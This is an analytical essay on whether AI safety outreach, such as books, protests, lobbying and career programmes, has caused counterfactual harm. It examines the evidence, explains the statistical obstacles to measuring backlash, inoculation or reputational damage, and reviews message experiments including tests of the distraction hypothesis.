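# Evidence on whether AI safety outreach has caused harm

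## The claims and what would count as evidence for them

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. AI safety outreach is any deliberate effort to bring such concerns to people outside the field, including through articles, talks, books, open letters, career advice, protests, videos and briefings for politicians.

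For about a decade, most outreach targeted elites. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging prestigious institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, one of EA's best-known organisations, advises people on careers and steers many towards AI.

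Campaigns for the general public came later. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a group that wants AI development halted, holds street protests, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Campaigners now also pay for sponsored videos. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single episode of the science show SciShow that it paid for drew 1.8 million.

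Critics, many of them inside the field, say that some AI safety outreach does counterfactual harm, meaning that it leads to a worse outcome than would have occurred without it. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018, since updated) explains the idea with a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. The student seems to help, but a passerby who was about to call an ambulance sees someone in charge and doesn't call, so the patient ends up worse off. Nobody at the scene would notice, which is why this kind of harm is easy both to allege and to deny.

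### Five harms that people allege

**Backlash** is opposition that outreach provokes, in attitudes or in organised action. For example, a safety group might advertise for a licensing law, and a trade association that had never followed the issue might hire three lobbyists the next month and cite the advertisements in its minutes. That would be observable backlash even if the advertisements persuaded every voter who saw them, because the trade association was never the intended audience. The narrower term *backfire effect* is when a message moves its own audience away from the position it was meant to support.

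**Inoculation** means that exposure to a weak version of an argument makes people more resistant to stronger versions later. Evidence for it has to come from how people respond to a stronger version, not from whether they disliked the weak one. For example, one group of students might hear a muddled talk about killer robots, then a year later read the same careful paper on AI risk as a group that didn't hear the talk. If the first group finds the paper less convincing, the talk inoculated them.

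**Reputational damage** is a lasting fall in how much an audience trusts or respects a field, group or idea, so a week of bad press is not enough. For example, if a panel of legislative aides rated the advice of AI safety groups at 6 out of 10, the rating might drop to 4 after an activist stormed a hearing. This would count as reputational damage if the rating were still 4 a year later and ratings of other technology groups hadn't changed.

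The two remaining harms often get mixed in with these, although both can occur when outreach persuades people completely.

Warnings about the power of AI could **speed up AI development** by leading people to build or fund it sooner. An investor might read a book about superintelligence, conclude mainly that the technology is close and lucrative, and fund a lab that would otherwise have opened three years later.

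Outreach **steers people into worse careers** when someone who takes its advice does less good than they would have without it. For example, a statistician might leave vaccine trials for an AI policy fellowship, fail to find a job afterwards, and drop out of both fields. One could detect this by comparing people who took the advice with similar people who never received it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a poll showing that the public likes AI safety groups has no bearing on whether those groups helped to start an AI company.

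### Who makes the claims, and on what basis

Some accusers have an obvious stake. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sacks's complaint doesn't describe a harm in the sense used here, since many campaigners would count public distrust of AI companies as a success. His causal claim is also shaky, because according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), worries about work, electricity costs and data centers were turning Americans against AI well before warnings of extinction reached a wide public. Lehane's charge has slightly more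 evidence behind it, because a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That links the alleged attacker to the book but doesn't establish whether the attack would have happened without it.

The more interesting claims come from people who share the movement's aims. 80,000 Hours argues that accidental harm is concentrated in "fragile fields", which have no settled reputation, poor feedback and no expert consensus. It writes that AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest that we recommend", because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. It lists six routes to harm: errors of judgement, reputational harm, diverting money and people from better projects, locking in a bad early choice, crowding out people who would have done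 the job better, and making a field harder to coordinate.

One mechanism in the article is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse", which applies when any one member of a group can act on behalf of all. It is relevant to outreach because anyone can do outreach alone. Suppose ten people independently judge a provocative campaign that would in fact do harm, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that nobody goes ahead is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 17%. The harmful campaign therefore happens about five times in six, even though the typical member of the group judged it correctly. This calculation doesn't show which real campaigns were harmful, and it assumes that people don't consult each other.

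The article relies heavily on invented examples, such as an unprepared fundraiser who puts donors off meeting anyone else with a similar idea. Its real cases range from Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who realised in 1847 that handwashing saved patients but whose hospital dropped the practice after miscommunications and political conflicts, to 80,000 Hours' own hasty hiring. Two of them concern the public image of effective altruism. One is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder professed effective altruism and later faced fraud charges. This shows that a field can suffer for the conduct of someone associated with it, but the conduct was not outreach. The other is a real outreach mistake, which 80,000 Hours reports having made itself. Early on, it got easy press coverage by promoting "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, though it wasn't sure this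 was the best option. Many people still think earning to give is the organisation's top recommendation, despite its repeated corrections.

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against mass outreach. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, published it in September 2025, shortly before the Yudkowsky and Soares book came out. Leicht argues that useful safety policy changes as the technology changes, but popular movements find it hard to change their demands. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be campaigning for something unworkable. Members also cannot see whether they are winning, because AI has no equivalent of the falling road deaths that let road safety campaigners move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht concludes that such a movement will drift and that more popular causes (jobs, the environment, dislike of big technology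 firms) will capture it.

Leicht also argues that organised campaigning could make things worse in two ways. First, it could make genuine public concern look manufactured. Leicht's example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because it looked like a real grassroots revolt, and that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed a revolt backed by safety donors. Second, "perceived crackpot protesters" would taint the expert organisations. This is a claim about the radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's radical members on support for its moderate ones. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as distinct, but expects shared funders to blur the distinction. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer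 that the effect can be positive or negative, and that violence most readily makes it negative.

Leicht's argument is good, but it relies entirely on forecast and analogy. The taint didn't occur in the moratorium fight, and Leicht says this is because PauseAI's part was too small to attract it. The analogies can also be used against the argument. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a coalition that couldn't be moved to a new issue, yet much of that coalition later regrouped around immigration under the same leader. The forecast is specific enough to check. If Leicht is right, officials should increasingly cite safety funding as a reason to ignore public opinion on AI.

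Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a more casual claim in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that someone working in safety could do net harm just by "being annoying", by talking to the wrong person at the wrong time. He had "heard lots of stories of this" but told none in detail. He argued that it is easier to turn people into opponents in AI than in global health, because nearly everybody wants fewer children to die, whereas in AI, whatever a person is trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite.

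Karnofsky put the odds that work in AI helps rather than hurts at worse than 51 to 49. That estimate covered all such work, including alignment research, and considered effects over billions of years, so it isn't a verdict on outreach, though readers sometimes take it as one. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60 to 40 reasonable for some technical work over a few decades. *Quotes*, a compilation of such remarks, expresses a stronger doubt, that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad without an arbitrary judgement. If that is right, it undermines confident claims of harmlessness as much as confident claims of harm.

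Safety advocates have also listed ways their work could do more harm than good. One list from June 2026 has eight entries, with a single line on outreach, about how activism can polarise people against the cause. Raising awareness also appears under the heading of accelerating AI. The other entries include bad regulation, a false sense of security, and the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The list gives no estimate of how likely or how large any of these effects is.

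*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is the only one of these inquiries that asked several people the same question. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for it and asked each whether the community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. Six thought the community could communicate better. Four said some voices push views that are too extreme or weird, naming Yudkowsky's certainty of doom and PauseAI's protests, while another, David Krueger, thought the field was too timid about sensational language. Three considered advocacy for a pause a mistake. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Safety concerns played some part in the founding of all three, so this is the allegation that outreach sped up AI. Three had the opposite complaint about outreach, that the movement had long underrated the public and government.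 Adam Gleave said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

These numbers are easy to misuse. McLean asked respondents to name mistakes, so they named some. Four people raised the theme, but the other thirteen did not necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI took part, though many respondents criticised it. Most importantly, every interviewee already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the sample contained none of the people whom extreme messages had supposedly driven away. Because of this survivorship bias, the four were guessing at other people's reactions. Insiders' guesses differ a good deal. In the discussion under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, one reader cringed at PauseAI's protests, while another doubted that they could be counterproductive, reasoning that most people already agree with the message.

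### The costs of saying nothing

Any assessment of the harms of AI safety outreach also has to count the harms of silence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses both. Too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable could make the whole subject seem inflammatory, but experts who fear being accused of crying wolf may understate risks, as some scholars argue climate scientists have done. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hold back warnings about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if the risk doesn't materialise. This doesn't show that warnings damage reputations, since people may expect blame they wouldn't receive.

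Soares believes this has already happened in AI. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that timid messaging has "probably been harmful to date", because people find it suspicious when someone who expects extinction asks only for annual reports. The evidence offered is a dinner at which an elected official turned out to be more worried than the advocates, and endorsements for the book. The publicity effort approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Soares acknowledges that the responses were filtered, since most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment.

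The same essay discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too meek, since politicians attacked it as ordinary red tape and never engaged with extinction. In Bayesian terms, an observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable each one makes it. If a veto was about as likely whether the bill was too bold or too timid, that ratio is near one and the veto should barely change anyone's view. Soares concedes that the episode didn't discriminate between the two explanations.

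In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, the originator of ControlAI's lobbying plan recalls experts warning that politicians couldn't bear to hear about superintelligence and extinction, and replies that they "were wrong". In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the signatories. The critic cited a recent parliamentary motion with 33 signatures, and inferred that a fair number of members dislike AI in general, so getting 35 of them to sign a statement against it is neither very hard nor very significant. The tally is evidence against the prediction that lawmakers would refuse to listen, but it isn't evidence of how the briefings affected those who didn't sign, or of whether the signatories will feel foolish in five years.

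### A scale of evidence

Claims of harm and claims of harmlessness can go on the same scale, from the weakest support to the strongest.

1. **Speculation** gives a reason why an effect could occur, without an instance of it. Leicht's forecast belongs here, as do the cry-wolf passage in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the June 2026 list, and the invented examples in the 80,000 Hours article.
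2. **Anecdote** offers a particular instance with nothing to compare it to. Lehane's account of the firebombing is one, and so are the story of Semmelweis and Soares's dinner and endorsements. Karnofsky only alludes to anecdotes, so that remark barely gets this far. McLean's interviews look like a survey, but on the question of who was put off they collect insiders' impressions of outsiders, and asking 17 people doesn't turn impressions into measurements.
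3. **Self-report** comes from people describing their own reactions, or from organisations describing their own effects. 80,000 Hours on earning to give and ControlAI on its lawmakers both sit here. An admission of error deserves somewhat more trust than a success story told while raising funds, but each still relies on its teller's guess about what would have happened otherwise.
4. **Before-and-after comparison** takes the same measurement on both sides of an event. The YouTuber Drew Spartz had a video flop, replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title, and saw it reach 10 million views, as The Philadelphia Inquirer relates. The comparison is suggestive about reach, though other things may have changed in the meantime, and views don't reveal what viewers came to think.
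5. **Traced case history** follows documents and testimony link by link from the outreach to the outcome, and tests rival explanations on the way. The minutes of the imaginary trade association would be one such link. None of the sources above attempts this for a harm.
6. **Randomised experiment** lets chance decide who receives a message, so that any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is due to the message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to one that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, a preregistered trial (the researchers fixed their plan in advance) of willingness to act on different AI harms among 3,467 British adults.

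The scale ranks methods by how well they isolate a cause, but the highest-ranked methods can't be used to study every harm. An experiment can test for a backfire effect in an afternoon, and for inoculation if researchers can bring the same people back. Nobody can randomly assign some countries to have a safety movement and then count the AI laboratories that open. A well-traced case history is about the best evidence anyone could get on whether outreach caused organised backlash or sped up AI, so the lack of an experiment showing these harms is not evidence that they didn't happen.

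## Why harm from outreach is hard to measure

An outreach campaign could persuade most of its audience, irritate a tenth of it, and turn out years later to have alienated one senator whose vote a safety law needed. It would still look like a success in nearly any study that someone would actually run. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, and they also make it about as hard to refute a false accusation of harm as to prove a true one.

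### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the outreach, so a before-and-after comparison uses the period before it as a substitute. This works if nothing else changed in the meantime, but a great deal else has changed in AI.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The best-known open letters on AI risk came out in 2023, the same year ChatGPT became widely known. If ChatGPT and the news about it had raised the share by 17 points, and the letters had put people off and lowered it by three, the chart would look the same as if the letters had caused the whole 14-point rise.

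In the years afterwards, public campaigning grew but concern stayed flat, which is just as ambiguous. A critic could present this as evidence of backlash, but without the campaigns concern might have fallen as people got used to chatbots.

### People who leave don't fill in surveys

The obvious way to find people whom outreach put off is to ask. Unfortunately, people whom a movement has put off tend not to answer its surveys. Let h be the share of the audience that the outreach harmed, r_h the rate at which those people respond, and r_n the rate at which everyone else does. Then the share of harmed people among the responses is

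h·r_h / (h·r_h + (1 − h)·r_n)

Surveys understate the harm from outreach if the people it put off are less likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 students attend a talk, and it puts 100 of them off AI safety for good. If 4% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900 reply to a survey a year later, the organisers get 184 replies, four of them from students the talk put off. They would report that the talk put off about 2% of attendees, when it put off 10%.

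Estimating the true rate of harm from a survey result is harder, because the survey doesn't measure how likely harmed and unharmed people are to reply. If 2% of respondents report harm, the true rate is 2% if everyone is equally likely to reply, 9% if unharmed people are five times as likely to reply, and 29% if they are twenty times as likely. The bias can also run the other way. If the 100 harmed students were furious and 40% of them replied, the organisers would report a rate of 18%.

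*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* tests the theory that people are more likely to answer a survey when its topic interests them, and that paying them weakens this effect. Rethink Priorities' *Help needed surveying non-EAs* describes an attempt to get round this problem in effective altruism (EA). The group called its information about why people don't engage "limited and skewed", since most of it came from people who had stayed. It had funding to recruit up to 200 people who had never joined or had left, asked readers of the EA Forum to pass the survey on to them, and let each respondent direct $100 to a charity. This is better than asking members, but people who have friends on the forum and see a charitable donation as a reward are probably not the ones EA put off most.

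### Small effects need very large samples

When harm takes the form of a slight shift in opinion, even a flawless experiment can miss it. Suppose one group sees a message and another doesn't, and their levels of support for some policy are p₂ and p₁. Each group needs roughly this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there isn't one. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% takes about 4,400 people per group, and detecting a fall from 50% to 49% takes about 39,000. One per cent of American adults is over two and a half million people, so a one-point fall isn't trivial, but samples big enough to detect it are rare. Even if Social Change Lab had split its 3,467 participants into only two groups, it could not have reliably detected a change smaller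 than about five points on a yes-or-no question like this.

Ordinary polls are too imprecise to reliably detect small changes in opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults hold that view, based on a survey of 2,140 people with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points. The margin of error for the change between two such polls is about 4.1 points, so a campaign could reduce national support for its cause by three points without the next poll providing much evidence of the loss.

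Small studies can also give misleading results. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommended that researchers calculate how often a statistically significant result would point in the wrong direction, and by how much it would exaggerate the true effect. If a message lowers support from 50% to 49%, a study with 1,000 people per group has about a 7% chance of producing a significant result. About one in nine of those significant results would make the message look helpful. The rest would show a fall of at least 4.4 points, more than four times the true effect. If many teams run small studies and publish only the striking results, readers will see reports of large backfires and large successes from messages that have little effect.

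Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described these calculations as having rhetorical value and not as a method to use in practice, which seems inconsistent with the original recommendation. The calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin called the largest challenge. The example above stipulates the true effect, so this criticism doesn't apply to it, but anyone who used the method on a real campaign would have to justify their guess about its effect.

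A study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that outreach is harmless. To show that, researchers would have to specify the largest fall in the measured outcome that they could tolerate, then show that the margin of error excludes any fall that large. If the limit is one point, this takes about as many participants as detecting a one-point fall.

### Averages can conceal a harmed minority

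Suppose a video moves 70% of its viewers three points towards supporting regulation on a 100-point scale, moves 10% ten points away, and leaves 20% where they were. The average change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = +1.1 points. An experiment that reported only this average would make the video look mildly successful, even though the video might have been a serious mistake if most of the 10% worked for legislators.

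Even a very large experiment can't show exactly how many people a video turned against regulation, because nobody can observe the same person's views both with and without the video. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out how much an experiment can reveal about the share of people an intervention makes worse off. For a yes-or-no outcome, that share is at least the fall in support, if there was one. It is at most the share who say yes without the intervention or the share who say no with it, whichever is smaller. So if 50% of people support regulation without the video and 51% support it with the video, the video turned between 0% and 49% of people against regulation. The upper figure is implausible, since the video would also have to turn 50% of people in favor, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people respond.

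Knowing more about the participants narrows the range. Suppose half the audience is Republican and half Democratic, support for regulation starts at 50% in both groups, and the video lowers it to 44% among Republicans and raises it to 58% among Democrats. Overall support is still 51%, but the video must have turned at least 6% of Republicans, or 3% of the whole audience, against regulation. Kallus applied this approach to a trial of job counselling in France. Moving unemployed people from private to public counselling would have slightly improved their chances of work on average. But once Kallus accounted for their characteristics, the data implied that the move would also leave some people jobless who would otherwise have found work.

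In Pew's surveys, the overall share of concerned Americans barely changed between 2024 and 2026, going from 51% to 52%, but there were larger changes within age groups. The share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Nobody knows how much outreach contributed to either change, if at all.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within one person. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an intervention harms half the population through each of two causal routes, yet leaves nobody worse off overall because each person's loss through one route is offset by a gain through the other. Outreach could easily work like this. A speech might convince someone that AI is dangerous and also that AI safety people are cranks. That person's support for regulation might not change, and the reputational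 damage would only appear when the same speaker later made a different request.

### Rare disasters

Effective altruists often argue that good done is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for much of the total. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that the reasons for believing this are also reasons to believe in a heavy tail of harm. If they are right, a type of project could be harmful overall even though nearly every example of it does good. Researchers could then measure every ordinary campaign perfectly and still not know whether outreach is harmful overall.

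For instance, say that 999 out of 1,000 campaigns each do one unit of good and the remaining one does 2,000 units of harm. The average campaign then does about one unit of harm. Someone who studied 50 of them at random would have a 95% chance of missing the only one that mattered, and would conclude that campaigns are reliably good. (The same goes for a rare campaign that did 2,000 units of good, so this isn't an argument for pessimism by itself.)

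The arguments that harm from outreach has a heavy tail vary in quality. One is that a project with a chance of achieving something huge also has some chance of crowding out a more competent person who would have achieved it, and that loss would be as large as the success. This is convincing when there is only one opening, such as a single meeting with a minister, but weaker for mass outreach, because one bad video doesn't stop anyone from making a better one.

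Kokotajlo and Oprea also point out that a project's effectiveness is the product of many factors, and that multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a heavy tail. But the product of positive numbers is always positive, so the argument implies a heavy tail of harm only if some factor can be negative and projects that go wrong aren't reliably small. I expect both conditions to hold often enough to matter for outreach, because trying to persuade people can push them the other way, and a video that does this can still reach ten million people.

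Before anyone has studied a project, its effects could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. This range reflects how little the person guessing knows, and it is compatible with every project having a small effect.

Extreme examples show that extreme outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Judging each example also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The usual example in AI safety is the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This would be an enormous harm if AI would otherwise have developed more slowly, but possibly a benefit if the same researchers would have built the same systems at companies that cared less about safety.

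The argument makes rare, very large harms from outreach plausible. It doesn't establish that they outweigh rare, very large benefits, which one would need to know to decide whether to do outreach.

In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer discussed another reason to expect indirect harm. If a movement is doing unusually well, a random intervention is more likely to move it down towards the average than further up. This argument applies somewhat to careless outreach, but people don't choose their campaigns at random, and in a field that is doing badly, a random intervention would be more likely to help.

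### Delay and shared blame

A student who hears a bad talk might not be able to harm AI safety efforts until twenty years later. Most follow-up is much shorter, and longer follow-up allows more time for other things to have caused any harm. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent links between a book and a law should be only about 33% sure of the whole chain.

Several groups may also contribute to the same harm, which makes it hard to attribute. Suppose ten groups run alarming advertisements, and any eight of them would have been enough to provoke technology companies into a lobbying campaign. Removing any one group would not have prevented the lobbying, so no group individually did counterfactual harm. If only eight had advertised, removing any one would have prevented it, so each would have been responsible for all of the harm. Funders who support several of these groups would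 do better to assess the advertisements' combined effect, because assessing each group separately greatly understates or overstates the harm.

Some of the harm from outreach falls on people whom no evaluation of it would cover. Dalton described Intentional Insights, an organisation whose spammy marketing seemed to be damaging effective altruism. One of the bigger harms was the time senior staff at other organisations spent persuading it to stop.

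### Who does the judging

Organisations that do outreach usually evaluate it themselves. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes that recruit or train people for AI safety. None had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, stated that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role. A figure like that can't reveal harm, because the other 75% would include anyone the course steered into a worse career without distinguishing them from the rest.

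One commenter on the audit wrote that such programmes "certainly aren't hurting anyone", but nobody has collected the data to check this. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship in the audit, replied that a major funder, Coefficient Giving, had investigated MATS in detail but never published the results. Kidd also argued that outside evaluators might lack the expertise to judge safety work. He may be right, but unpublished evaluations don't help anyone else judge it. Some organisations are more forthcoming. 80,000 Hours has counted negative plan changes as well as positive ones, and the training programme ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit.

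Critics also have motives for their views. People who want the field to concentrate on quiet work with officials have a reason to believe that loud campaigns do damage, and people who run loud campaigns have a reason to believe that timidity does. These motives don't refute their claims, but when a survey result of 2% could mean 29%, people can easily interpret the evidence to fit what they prefer.

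### Designs that would do better

Inviting applicants at random lets researchers compare people who were invited with similar people who were not. Intuition is a poor substitute for this comparison. For example, researchers found that Scared Straight, a programme meant to reduce crime, increased it. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two preregistered trials, one of a one-hour advice call with 134 applicants and one of a nine-week online course with 321. The charity invited about half of the applicants at random, sent the rest an apology, and surveyed both groups six months later.

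The charity's own analysis found tentative signs of benefit. However, more people dropped out of the control groups than the invited groups, so the groups were no longer comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none statistically significant. Even with no dropouts, the trials could reliably detect only large effects, about half a standard deviation for the calls and a third for the course. The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This avoided the dropout problem, but it was probably too soon for most people to have changed careers.

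For mass campaigns, staggered launches are more practical. A group that plans to advertise in 40 cities could start in ten of them each month, in random order, and compare the cities that have seen the advertisements with those still waiting. News about AI would reach all of them, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much. The design fails if the advertisements spread online to the waiting cities, and it can't detect a harm that takes more than three months to appear, because by then the campaign has started in every city.

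Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants just above and just below a programme's cut-off. Those two groups are probably similar, and most programmes already score their applicants. Researchers could look up both groups in public records eighteen months later, with the applicants' consent or another proper legal basis. Most programmes are too small to do this alone (MATS has about 60 scholars in a cohort and LASR Labs 12 to 16), so they would have to pool their data. A commenter who works with ML4Good objected that the programme exists mainly for its top three participants, whose outcomes a comparison at the cut-off would not measure. That is a fair objection to using the design to measure benefits, but it matters less for harm, since borderline applicants are arguably the ones most likely to leave a good career and then fail to find a job in AI safety. Researchers would have to look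 for that outcome specifically. Under Thomas-Walters's proposed measure, full-time work on AI safety, a vaccine researcher who moved into a less useful safety job would count as a success.

To deal with survivorship bias, organisers have to follow up the people who left or never joined. Future Academy, a fellowship, surveyed its 30 highest-ranked rejected applicants for comparison, but only 14 replied. In a study of harm with that response rate, up to 53% of the group could have been harmed even if all 14 replies reported no harm. Organisers can reduce the missing data by collecting contact details before the outreach begins, paying people to respond, and checking public records for the rest. They can then publish the range of possible harm rates, from assuming that none of the people they couldn't find were harmed to assuming that all of them were.

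A sample is unlikely to include a rare disaster, so the best available way to study those is still to trace individual cases. For other harms, it would help a lot if organisers and critics agreed before a campaign on what would count as harm, including a threshold, a date and a neutral person to measure it. For example, they might agree that the campaign did harm if, a year after it starts, legislative aides in the states where it ran rate AI safety groups at least half a point lower out of 10 than aides in randomly chosen states where it didn't.

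## Experiments that test AI risk messages on the public

Researchers have tested warnings about AI on thousands of members of the public. The warnings generally made people more worried about AI, as intended. But the experiments cover only some of the harms critics allege. People also often cite evidence that a message is weak as evidence that it does harm.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

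The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

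Participants saw five news headlines with a few lines of text, except for a control group that saw none. The headlines were about existential threats for one group, immediate harms for another, and AI's benefits for a third. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

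The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests (the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses).

In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third study, which was meant to replicate the first two, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Participants in the second study included Britons, and each was asked about one randomly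 chosen harm of each type, while those in the third were Americans and were asked about all the harms. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi correctly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in their title.

This design could have detected a backfire effect because it had a control group. The third study could reliably detect average changes in impact ratings as small as about 0.4 points out of ten. The headlines made people more concerned about the risk they described, rather than backfiring.

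This is a less direct test of distraction than it seems, because participants rated each risk separately and could give every risk a high score. Distraction requires risks to compete for something scarce, so a better test would make people choose, for example by dividing a budget between risks. The first two studies did ask participants to rank outcomes, but the published conclusion relies on the separate ratings. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the rankings support the same conclusion.

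### Distracted institutions

Most people who make the distraction argument think talk of extinction has changed what lawmakers, journalists and companies do, and this worries them more than how survey participants rate deepfakes.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a forceful version of this case for AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. In the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to evidence that their product was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have a new strategy of advertising enormous future harms so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened to impose costly rules on discrimination and deepfakes. By September,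 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating an open letter's warning about extinction, and seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

If this account is correct, the harm could be large, and no survey of the public would detect it. But the evidence is mostly that one event followed another. Kayser-Bril doesn't show that the extinction warning influenced von der Leyen's later position, and companies had many other ways to lobby against the Act. The account also mainly accuses companies. AI safety outreach would share the blame only if campaigners gave the companies a story they couldn't have told as convincingly themselves. This is more plausible than Kayser-Bril's article suggests. The article attributes the warning to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety,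 a nonprofit, published it, and hundreds of researchers signed it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument more carefully. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They also include the premise that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

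Their answers on causation are fairly strong. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right.

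Other parts of their reply are weaker. They note that attention isn't always zero-sum, and that public interest in AI ethics and funding for it grew or held steady while talk of existential risk increased. But nearly everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT, so interest and funding might have grown even more without that talk. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, and they call the argument "largely unsupported" rather than false. They have a stake in the debate too, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

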